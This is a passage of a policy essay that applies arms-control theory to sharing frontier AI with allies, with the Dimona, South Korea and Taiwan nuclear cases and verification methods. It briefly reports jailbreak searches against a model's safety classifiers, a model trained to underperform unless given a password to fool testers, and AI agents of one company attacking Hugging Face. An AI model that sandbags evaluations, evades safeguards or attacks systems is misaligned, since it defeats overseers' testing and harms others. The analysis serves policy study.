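| Hard to tell apart | Few | Detecting cheating | Nuclear technology | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Many | Inspectors learn too much | Warships | Limits without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | Both | Anti-satellite weapons from 1970 | No agreement |

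Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts stressed differences in the rockets themselves.

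A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the nuclear non-proliferation treaty needed inspectors. Governments could accept inspections because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

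The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not use inspectors, which avoided the problem of inspectors learning too much. Governments relied instead on their intelligence services, which could recognise a battleship under construction.

Unlike with rockets, the civil and military uses of space technology became harder to separate. In the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, which involved frequent rendezvous in orbit. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. The United States insisted that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. By then, armies and shipping companies both relied on satellites, and a 1984 report by the Reagan administration warned that inspections could expose sensitive information. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989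 failed.

### How strong the evidence is

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform. Five of these changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. States reached an agreement in only one of the five cases in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions. They reached some agreement in 21 of the other 24 cases, although three of those agreements were imposed on countries defeated in war.

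This is better than picking a few convenient examples, but five dead-zone cases is a small sample. One of them, motor vehicles, counts as strong support even though the data include no attempt to limit them. The same two researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and someone who knows that talks failed may be quicker to say that a technology's civil and military uses are hard to distinguish.

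A bigger difficulty for AI is that Vaynman and Volpe's test excluded components such as microprocessors and technologies such as electricity that improve other weapons. They explain that including these would have biased the test in their theory's favor, since governments had little reason to limit them in the first place. Frontier AI is in some ways more like electricity than like a missile, so applying the theory to it goes beyond the evidence. The closest case in the data is cyber weapons, which have been in the dead zone since 1969.

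Of the five technologies that changed category, satellites, drones and biotechnology moved into the dead zone, but rockets and firearms became easier to tell from their civil counterparts. This gives some reason to hope that designers and governments may be able to influence which category AI ends up in.

### Where frontier AI fits

Civil and military uses of a frontier model are hard to distinguish on every criterion. A hospital and a military cyber command can use identical weights, produced by the same training and run on the same kind of chip. Switching the model from one use to the other takes only as long as typing a new request.

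Vaynman and Volpe expected any signs of military use to be hidden in an AI system's source code. A general-purpose model may contain even fewer such signs, because its purpose depends mostly on the instructions it receives. An inspector with a complete copy of the weights could learn the model's capabilities but not how its holder uses it.

Civil and military uses of AI are also highly integrated. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes armed forces that run AI on commercial cloud services and adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet have all sought contracts with the Pentagon and allied defence ministries. Each extra use costs little. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

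*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls civil and military AI "completely inseparable". It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which it considers separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment. Vaynman and Volpe rate civil and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, but the two views are compatible. Civil and military enrichment plants look alike, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while bombs typically use about 90%.

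*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has found a similar measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Civil and military uses can be separated to some extent in systems built to do one job. A missile that uses AI to recognise tanks has no civil use, so states could limit it without deciding anything about AI in general. Some of its software may still have civil uses. Bego suggests that targeting technology from drones could also help monitor remote oil and gas installations. The uses of small drones are harder to separate, because a delivery drone and an armed one may share nearly everything except the payload.

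The civil and military uses of a data centre are hard to tell apart from the outside. A satellite photograph shows the size of the building and its power supply, but not whether a bank or an air force is using the chips inside. One site may serve both in the same hour, so an inspector who went inside could learn about both.

Governments can count chips, so they can limit how many a country has. But the same chip can help train a model for weather forecasts or one for hacking. A cap on chips restricts both uses, so an ally that accepted a cap would give up some economic growth as well as some military power.

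### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think states could control a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would be easy to distinguish from other AI work because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites could find and which would be filled with identifiable AI chips. Checking it would reveal few other secrets, because no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. Its owner could further reduce the risk of revealing secrets by keeping the project's training computers separate from those that run military AI.

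They also argue that the checks could work even if they were far from perfect. In their model of the race, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

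The threshold is low because a state that races alone gains little in the model. If its payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to a 50% chance that its rival holds back. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring military dominance might choose a payoff nearer to 9. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they think even the winner would risk war, loss of control of its AI and the end of its democracy.

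Their description of the project does not fit 2026 well, because private companies train and sell the frontier models. An attempt to build superintelligence could therefore look from outside like work on next year's product. If superintelligence arrives through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, there may be no single training run that stands out.

The claim that frontier AI has little integration into civil and military work is also weak. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale the day it announced the model. By the time a company came close to superintelligence, banks, ministries and armed forces would probably depend on its previous model. Inspectors who studied the new model's design would also learn about the one already in use.

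Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better methods greatly reduced its scale. There are signs of such a reduction. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training of an existing base model. GLM-5.3 is far from superintelligence, but it shows that an important advance does not always require a conspicuous new building.

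In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI. If such a programme had its own site and no customers, outsiders could find it more easily than a company's project, and an inspection would expose fewer commercial secrets. Governments could get some of the same benefits by requiring companies to do their largest training runs at separate sites. The companies would then be unable to switch chips between training and serving customers, which could be expensive. An ally that wanted to train its own models without alarming China might still think the expense worthwhile.

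### What an ally receives, and what a rival sees

A supplier of conventional weapons can partly limit what an ally can do with them. The United States can send air-defence missiles and withhold bombers, and a rival can see which ones arrive. Vaynman and Volpe adapted distinguishability from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states cooperate more easily when they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

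A government that supplies a frontier AI model has little control over whether the recipient uses it for civil or military purposes. Suppose the United States gives Poland a copy of a model to protect Polish hospitals. The health ministry can use it to find flaws in the hospitals' software, which some Russian hospitals may also run. Poland's military cyber command could use the same copy against Russia without modifying it.

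Poland may not intend to use a frontier AI model for attacks but still be unable to prove it. Suppose Russia initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Poland is using the model for attacks, and Poland shows Russian officials the model at work in a hospital. An honest government could arrange such a visit 95% of the time, and a dishonest one 90% of the time. After the visit, Russia's estimate should fall only to 29%. If a dishonest government could arrange the visit only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to 4%. Whether the dishonest government's figure is closer to 90% or 10% depends on distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell civil use from military use.

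This affects how Russia prepares. If it would lose 5 units by taking precautions and 50 in an attack it had not prepared for, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, so Russia should take them at 29% but not at 4%. The precautions could be harmless, such as faster repairs to its own software, but they could also include breaking into Polish networks in advance, which would make the hospitals less safe than Washington intended.

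The effect of a single transfer is easy to overstate. Russian planners probably already assume that the United States would use its own models to help Poland in a war, and that Polish hackers do what they can with open-weight models. If so, giving Poland a copy of a US model would add little to their fears. A transfer would worry an adversary more if the ally had stayed out of cyber operations, or might attack when the United States would not.

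### One model with different safeguards

AI companies have tried to create civil versions of their models by restricting access to the most dangerous capabilities. The clearest example is Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems called classifiers examine requests to Fable 5. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It lifted the safeguards in some of these areas for users of Mythos 5.

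The company reported that these safeguards did well in early tests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get past the classifiers, and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short trial, and within days of the launch Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to the June directive. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it received. That is hard to reconcile with how well older models did when Anthropic gave them the Amazon tasks.

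The classifiers sort requests by subject rather than intention, so a hospital engineer and a criminal who each ask for help finding software flaws both get the older model. An ally could use Fable 5 for tax records or translation, but it would need Mythos 5 for the best help with network defence, and Mythos 5 also helps with attacks.

Suppliers can better separate defence from attack by checking who the user is. With Opus 4.7, an earlier model, Anthropic blocked high-risk cyber requests but invited security professionals who wanted to look for flaws or test defences to join a verification programme. It also planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. An allied government's laboratory could then work on gene therapy without gaining a better hacking tool, although some of the same skills could help someone design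 a dangerous virus.

The arrangement continued in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. As long as Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, allies could buy the civil version but not the one best suited to defending their networks.

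Strict safeguards also drive away legitimate users. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such safeguards. An allied ministry with the same complaint might switch to an open-weight model that no supplier controls.

### What changes when the ally holds the weights

When the supplier hosts the model, it can enforce the difference between the two versions. It decides which safeguards apply to each account, so a health ministry cannot turn its Fable 5 account into a Mythos 5 account on its own. The supplier can also check request records for misuse. Anthropic keeps these records for 30 days for its strongest models.

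A rival can't see which safeguards an ally's model has. Chinese officials would have to take an American company's word for which version Japan was using. Even if they believed the company, it could change the safeguards on every ally's account at the start of a crisis. By Vaynman and Volpe's measure of conversion speed, this is a worse problem than the rockets of the 1960s, which needed new warheads before they could be converted. Different safeguards therefore help Washington limit what an ally does, but do little to reassure the ally's rivals.

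Once the ally has the weights, the supplier also loses most of its control. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that the safeguards are a configuration layer, separate from the weights, that the supplier applies when the model runs. An ally with the weights could leave that layer out. A copy of Fable 5 would then be Mythos 5 without its remaining safeguards. The supplier can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the ally could retrain it to accept them.

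A safer copy would have to lack the dangerous skill itself. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The finished model was less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence for the method because Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general. Even if the method works, an ally with the weights might restore the skill through further training. A model that is bad at finding flaws would also be of little use to an ally that wanted to check its power grid for them.

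Governments could instead agree to ban certain uses of AI, whichever version they have. Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour in this way when a technology is in the dead zone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states go on making them. Allies could promise one another, and perhaps their rivals, not to use AI against hospitals or water supplies in peacetime. They could detect an attack without inspecting a model, since a hospital would notice if its computers stopped working. But they could enforce the rule only after the damage was done, and the victim would still have to find out which country had caused it.

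## Checking what allies do with the technology

American officials already check some of the weapons that the United States sells to allies by visiting the depot and comparing serial numbers with a list. This works for a missile because it can be in only one place, but an ally could show inspectors its copy of a frontier model while running a second copy in another building. The premise of observability requires the United States to know what its allies have and how they use it well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

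### Four promises an ally might make

Before sharing a model, Washington might ask an ally to secure the weights, pass nothing on, respect limits on use, and stay below a capability ceiling. The ceiling would matter mainly for an ally that trains its own models or retrains its copy of an American one.

| Undertaking | Example of a breach | Evidence it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secure | A ministry drops the agreed safeguards and a contractor copies the file | Missing safeguards, unusual network traffic, a copy that turns up elsewhere |
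| Pass nothing on | The ally gives a neighbour a copy | Records of the transfer, an informant, a copy that turns up elsewhere |
| Respect limits on use | A cyber command uses a model meant for hospitals against a rival | Records of requests, traces on the victim's computers |
| Stay below a ceiling on capability | The ally secretly trains a stronger model | Chip purchases, power use, hiring, test results |

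An ally can break its security commitments long before anyone steals anything, for example by giving too many staff access to the model's weights. An inspector could find that quickly. Theft is much harder to detect, because the original weights are still there afterward. A supplier could make tiny changes to each ally's copy, so that a recovered copy could be traced to the ally it came from. These changes would not show whether a thief took the copy or an official gave it away, and retraining might remove them.

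Traces on a victim's computers may identify an attacker, but they rarely show which model helped, if any did. Records of requests show what an ally asked for, but they are weaker evidence of why it asked, because civilian and military uses of AI are hard to tell apart. For example, a hospital engineer and a military hacker may type the same words.

Allies must define a limit on AI capability before they can check compliance with it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when governments should relax a treaty limiting AI and finds that the conditions easiest to verify tend to be poor measures of danger. The same is true of the limits themselves. Two governments can agree on how much computing went into a model, but they may argue for months about whether it is dangerously good at hacking.

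### The visits to Dimona

Israel deceived American inspectors for most of the 1960s. It was a friendly state that relied on American goodwill, but not an ally, because it had no defence treaty with the United States. According to the National Security Archive (2015), a private institute that publishes declassified records, American diplomats first heard of the secret nuclear site at Dimona from an American company official in the summer of 1960. When the American ambassador asked about the site during a flight, an Israeli official improvised an answer about a textile plant.

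A reactor produces plutonium inside its fuel, and a bomb-maker needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. In December 1960 an American intelligence committee correctly concluded that Israel's Dimona site would have such a plant and that the project was for weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found no other American report as clear. Later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s, by which time American scientists had visited the site repeatedly and seen nothing suspicious.

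Cohen and Burr (2021) reconstruct these visits in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*. The first team, in May 1961, accepted that Dimona was a civilian research centre and reported that "nothing had been concealed from them." President Kennedy pressed for regular visits in a series of stern letters, and in the summer of 1963 Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, agreed to periodic visits. That September, Eshkol told senior colleagues he feared the Americans would discover the reprocessing plant, then under construction. A team spent 11 hours at Dimona in January 1964 and believed it had inspected every significant facility.

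For the next visit, the State Department wanted at least two days, full access to buildings and operating records, independent measurements, and the right to trace any plutonium. Eshkol refused. He said the visitors must be guests of Israel, not inspectors, and Washington did not object. The team that came on 30 January 1965 had ten hours and could not enter every building, yet it found "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme. In its report, which the National Security Archive has released, the team called the Israelis cooperative, although the Israelis had discouraged a longer visit.

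None of the nine American teams that visited Dimona between 1961 and 1969 learned of the six-storey underground plant. Anonymous Israelis later told the journalist Seymour Hersh that Israel had shown the visitors a fake control room. Cohen and Burr blame the failure first on American ignorance of what France had agreed to supply. American officials also assumed that Israel had no reprocessing plant, that building one would take a new political decision and about two more years, and that they would notice if this happened.

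The better evidence came from outside the site. Israel had bought uranium from Argentina and secretly ordered nuclear-capable missiles from a French company. In February 1967, according to Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*, Israeli sources told the American embassy that the plutonium plant was complete or nearly complete, and American officials estimated that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. Israel assembled two nuclear devices during the Six-Day War that June. The United States eventually accommodated the programme through a secret understanding between President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir in September 1969. The public learned what Dimona contained only in 1986, from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there.

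### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States, but its president, Park Chung-hee, doubted that Washington would honour it. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History* dates the start of Park's secret weapons programme, Project 890, to 1972 and Washington's discovery of it to late 1974.

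*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes how American officials inferred the programme's existence from South Korea's attempts to buy sensitive technology abroad, including a French reprocessing plant. A French diplomat confirmed the negotiations to the Americans. President Park had made the programme harder to hide by telling Korean journalists that he had ordered atomic bombs to be ready by 1977. By early 1975 a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, was reporting that "something is clearly afoot" (National Security Archive, 2017).

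South Korean officials insisted that the French plant was for research and pointed out that Japan was doing the same thing. Their ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to produce weapons material. An American official replied that if it ran without interruption for a year, it could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador admitted that this was "devastating".

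Washington then put pressure on both the suppliers and Seoul. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, joined the effort, and a French official said France would accept cancellation if the French company recovered its costs. In one memorandum, released by the National Security Archive, American officials proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits. Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff advised Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that maximum pressure might antagonise the Koreans. The administration applied a good deal of pressure anyway. Park gave up the French plant in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December.

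*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a 1978 CIA report to explain why Park yielded. American officials had threatened to end both the alliance and their support for South Korea's nuclear power industry. American forces had also shown new resolve against North Korea, and Project 890 was performing badly. Work on missiles resumed in September 1977. In 1978 the CIA found no sign that South Korea was designing a bomb or acquiring plutonium, but some researchers still wanted to keep the option open. They had also learned what Washington watched, and the missile team had decided not to upgrade its radar with American technology because the purchase might expose the programme.

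Taiwan, which also had an American defence treaty at the time, concealed its nuclear work from both international inspectors and Washington. According to The Diplomat (2016), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered attempts to make weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium. In September 1976 Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the United States not to build reprocessing facilities. The next year inspectors caught Taiwan trying to use spent fuel outside its research reactor, against the rules. The Carter administration applied more pressure, but in 1978 the American embassy still thought Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA finally forced Taiwan to turn its research away from weapons by smuggling a key figure out of the programme.

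These cases came to light, so they can't show how often allies cheat. Other allies, including Japan and West Germany, accepted inspections and did not build bombs. South Korea and Taiwan increasingly doubted American protection, which suggests that an ally is most likely to hide something when it fears abandonment. The cut-offs of 2026 caused a much milder form of that fear among allies.

Both governments also needed foreign equipment, so Washington could question a supplier or withhold equipment. An ally that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would also need foreign chips, but it may not need to buy anything to misuse a model it already has.

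### When cheating pays

The American response to a breach also affects how good the inspections need to be. In the simplest model, an ally cheats when the gain is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an ally would gain 1 unit by secretly using a model for attacks it had promised not to make. If the penalty is 10 units, a 10% probability of detection is enough to deter it. If Washington needs the ally's bases and would impose a penalty of only 2, the probability has to reach 50%.

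This assumes the ally keeps its gain after it is caught. If Washington can also take the gain away, weaker inspections are enough, because the ally then profits only when it escapes detection.

| Penalty | Detection needed if the ally keeps the gain | Detection needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | No level is enough | 67% |

If an ally misuses hosted access, the supplier can close its account, though the ally keeps whatever it has learned. An ally with its own copy of the weights keeps nearly all of the gain from misuse. Inspections therefore need to be better for allies that have the weights than for those with hosted access, but they are also harder to carry out.

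The two Asian governments could have lost American protection, so their situation was close to the first row, while Israel's came to resemble the last. According to the history website Bunk, Kennedy had warned in 1963 that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized". Cohen and Burr think President Johnson also could have used considerable leverage, but he weighed non-proliferation against other interests. An Israeli leader could reasonably conclude that discovery would be unpleasant but survivable.

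Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence further. If one ally in 20 is cheating, and a check catches half of the cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest allies, only about a third of the flagged allies will be guilty. Washington would be right to hesitate before punishing any of them, and a cheating ally would know this. If that hesitation halves the expected penalty from 10 to 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles from 10% to 20%.

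### What inspectors learn along the way

Better detection usually means more intrusive inspection, which can be dangerous for an honest state. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this tradeoff to explain why governments spend so much on arms races that they would all be better off without. In its model, one state may arm in secret, and another can tolerate this, respond at some loss to itself, or offer a deal. An attempt to arm succeeds in any period with probability λ. The other state notices the attempt with probability τ, which rises if the first state admits inspectors.

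Coe and Vaynman assume that successful cheating soon becomes public, because a newly armed state wants others to know its strength. If cheating has a 20% chance of success (λ) and monitoring has a 30% chance of detecting it (τ), the chance that it comes to light is λ + τ(1 − λ), or 44%. But an ally that had secretly retrained an AI model for espionage would keep its success hidden, so the chance of discovery would be only 30%. Agreements about AI may therefore need closer monitoring than Coe and Vaynman's model implies.

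For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterrence requires transparency (τ) of at least 40% and the inspected state can safely allow 60%, an agreement is possible. If it can safely allow only 30%, no agreement is possible, even if both governments sincerely want one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

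Inspections can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement being checked. Iraq faced this risk after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that had hidden them also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who examined it could learn how to overthrow him. The United States was trying to do that, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons. Similarly, if an ally's server room also holds unrelated secrets, its refusal to open the room is poor evidence that it is breaking the agreement.

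The superpowers worked around this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated the removal of their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory, so the two sides settled for narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

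Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, and in each one governments had other reasons for disagreeing. But the conflict between inspection and security seems especially sharp for frontier AI used in network defence. To confirm that Japan uses a model only to protect its power grid, an inspector would want to read the model's reports on that grid, which list the flaws Japan has not yet repaired.

### Whether friendship helps

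In Coe and Vaynman's model, states fear that the inspecting side will use what it learns against them in a war or an arms race. Japan does not expect an American attack, so it should find American inspectors much less threatening than Iraq did. Allies also share many military secrets already, and a free press makes a democracy easier to watch without inspectors.

Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed its military weakness to France, a friendly country. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack. By the early 1930s, its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the head of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing the shortage would have given France less reason to trust the guarantee. An ally today might similarly hide how badly it protects its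 networks, for fear that Washington would stop sharing intelligence with it.

An ally may also keep secrets from the United States itself. Its intelligence service may spy on American companies or negotiate quietly with a government that Washington dislikes. Even if the ally trusts the American inspectors completely, their report is another document a rival could steal.

Sometimes the inspecting power wants to share the results. Johnson hoped to calm the Middle East by telling Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful. National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) records that Eshkol strongly objected because he wanted to keep Nasser guessing. An ally with a frontier model might likewise want to keep China guessing about its cyber forces. A little uncertainty could help deter an attack, but it could also frighten China into preparing one.

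Friendship between governments probably helps most with checking that the model weights are secure. The ally and the supplier both lose if a rival steals the model, so an honest ally has good reason to welcome a visitor who finds a weakness. Friendship helps less with checking limits on use, where the two governments may want different things. When they do, the supplier tends to ask politely, accept the tour it is offered and avoid an argument, as the United States did at Dimona.

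A third party could examine the evidence and tell Washington only whether the ally had kept its promise. Coe and Vaynman think this could, in principle, remove the conflict between checking on the ally and protecting its secrets, but both governments would have to trust the monitor. Iraq's experience with supposedly neutral inspectors gives some reason for doubt.

### Counting chips and computing

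Technical checks are most useful when, like the missile sensor, they measure one narrow thing. Counting chips shows how much AI an ally could train or run. Export licences and sales records already give Washington a rough count of the chips sold to each buyer. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was operating in.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. The registry would miss smuggled chips and any that an ally had stockpiled before it began. It also could not show what a registered chip was doing. Training a frontier model in secret would take so many chips that a good registry might well expose it, but an ally could run an extra copy of a finished model on a few machines that it had declared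 as office equipment.

Governments could also require data centres to report how much computation each training run uses. Finke notes that a cap on training computation would not stop progress, because data and methods keep improving. At the pace of improvement Kembery cites, developers could train a much stronger model under the same cap two years later.

Inspections would also have to be frequent. In 1964 American officials worried that two years without a visit would give Israel time to build a reprocessing plant. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so one could be built entirely between annual visits.

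### Guarantees built into the hardware

A chip with a built-in way to verify how it was used would solve part of this problem. Aarne and Petrie describe a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", in which a small security processor shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could prove certain facts about the chip's use, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the data. It might also block work that broke the rules.

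An ally would have to trust that the device had no backdoor for the United States. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest open designs that every government can examine, or two security processors from different makers that must agree. They think the cost would be bearable even if it rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

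Hardware guarantees protect a ceiling on capability much better than they protect a model's weights, because production checks are more likely to catch tampering when many devices are compromised. If inspectors take apart one device in every thousand, the chance that they catch at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices but 1% for ten. A government that wanted to train a large model secretly would need many compromised chips, while one might be enough to extract the weights of a finished model. The devices also would not monitor older chips that lack them, or what an official did with an exploit after copying it to a laptop.

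None of this was ready for use between governments in 2025. Commercial security modules existed, but Aarne and Petrie doubted the modules would withstand a determined state. A year later, Finke hoped governments would build hardware to enforce an agreement, but he assumed in his analysis that they could not rely on it. He thought that without such hardware, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

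### Records kept by the supplier

Hosted access is by far the best method in use today for checking whether allies respect limits on use. It gives the supplier the most detailed evidence because every request goes to the supplier's computers. The supplier can search those requests for forbidden work and see when an account suddenly becomes busy.

The records still have gaps. Anthropic keeps them for only 30 days for its strongest models, so an investigator who hears of a problem after six weeks may find nothing. An ally could divide an attack into innocent-looking requests, or do the suspicious parts with an open-weight model on its own machines. The supplier also has to notice what its records contain, which OpenAI was slow to do when its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

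The same records expose the ally's weaknesses to a foreign company, and perhaps to that company's government. Automatic searches that pass on only suspicious requests would reduce the exposure, but the ally would then have to trust the people who decide what counts as suspicious.

### Keeping the weights in a locked box

An ally that holds the weights could keep them encrypted on machines that unlock them only while the model is running. Inspectors could seal the machines, check the limits on outgoing data and review who had entered the room. They could also grade the arrangement against RAND's security levels. Most of this uses ordinary equipment, and chips that keep data encrypted during use were already on sale by 2025.

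Such chips protect data best from outsiders. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several leading versions of this protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. An ally has physical access to its own servers, so encryption alone can't stop it from copying the data if it is determined to.

The supplier could keep control of the key and renew it every month, so that it could refuse renewal if the ally blocked an inspection. But the ally would then depend on the supplier again, and a ministry that wanted its own copy in case it was cut off might not accept the condition. Even perfect custody would not show whether the ally used the model for defence or attack.

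### Testing by a government institute

An institute such as AISI can test whether an ally's model exceeds an agreed ceiling. This method was in regular use by 2026 for companies' new models, although the dispute over AISI's access showed that testers need permission. Testing reveals fewer secrets than inspecting how the ally uses the model, because the institute does not need to see the ally's networks or data.

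Testers can examine only the model that the ally submits. An ally could keep a stronger one elsewhere, much as Israel showed visitors the reactor at Dimona but kept them away from the underground plant. It could also train a model to perform badly unless the request contained a password, or retrain an approved model after the test. A poor result shows that the testers did not get the model to perform a task, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could.

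### People who might talk

An insider may be more useful than a sensor for checking all four undertakings. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for violations even if the hardware they propose works. However, recruiting informants in an allied government is risky, and the discovery of one could harm the alliance more than a small violation would. A legal channel for officials to report violations would cause less offence, if the ally agreed to it.

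A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Project 890 had about 50 people working on warheads and more than 250 on missiles. If each of 300 people had a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did so within a year. If only five people knew that a ministry had made an extra copy of a model, the chance at the same rate would be 5%. Even 1% may be too high for loyal staff, since the underground plant at Dimona operated for about 20 years before Vanunu described it to a newspaper.

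## Ways of sharing, from hosted access to joint development

An ally will accept American checks more readily if it gets something valuable in return, and analysts in Washington disagree about how much to offer. Winter-Levy sorts their views into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion would sell them widely and fast, so that other countries depend on American products before China has good alternatives. Supporters of leverage would bargain with each country separately for concessions, such as better protection for model weights or even support in a United Nations vote.

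Restricting access to frontier AI makes most sense if major breakthroughs are near, because even a short lead would then matter. Critics reply that AI will take decades to spread through economies, as electricity did, and that restrictions create competitors, as they think American controls on commercial satellites may have done. If the United States let the technology spread, however, it would lose much of its influence over something that might prove decisive.

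Using access to U.S. technology as leverage looks like a sensible compromise, but negotiations take time and Washington can misjudge what its technology is worth. An industry source told Winter-Levy that separate chip limits for each country could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far the United States trusts each state. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most countries, but Washington has since rescinded the policy, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

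Whichever strategy it prefers, Washington also has to choose a form of sharing. The table compares five forms and shows which of the six premises each form makes easier or harder to satisfy.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How either side can leave | What the ally gives up | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access under licence | The supplier and its government | The supplier closes the account, or the ally changes supplier | Privacy and a guaranteed supply | Safe custody, lasting alignment, selectivity, observability | Deterrence |
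| Weights in the ally's facility under shared control | Both governments, while the locks hold | The supplier withholds the next model, or the ally breaks the locks | Free use of its own copy | Deterrence | Safe custody, observability |
| US-led joint project | Mainly Washington | Members withdraw money and staff, or Washington ends their access | Money and separate frontier programmes | Selectivity, observability | Safe custody |
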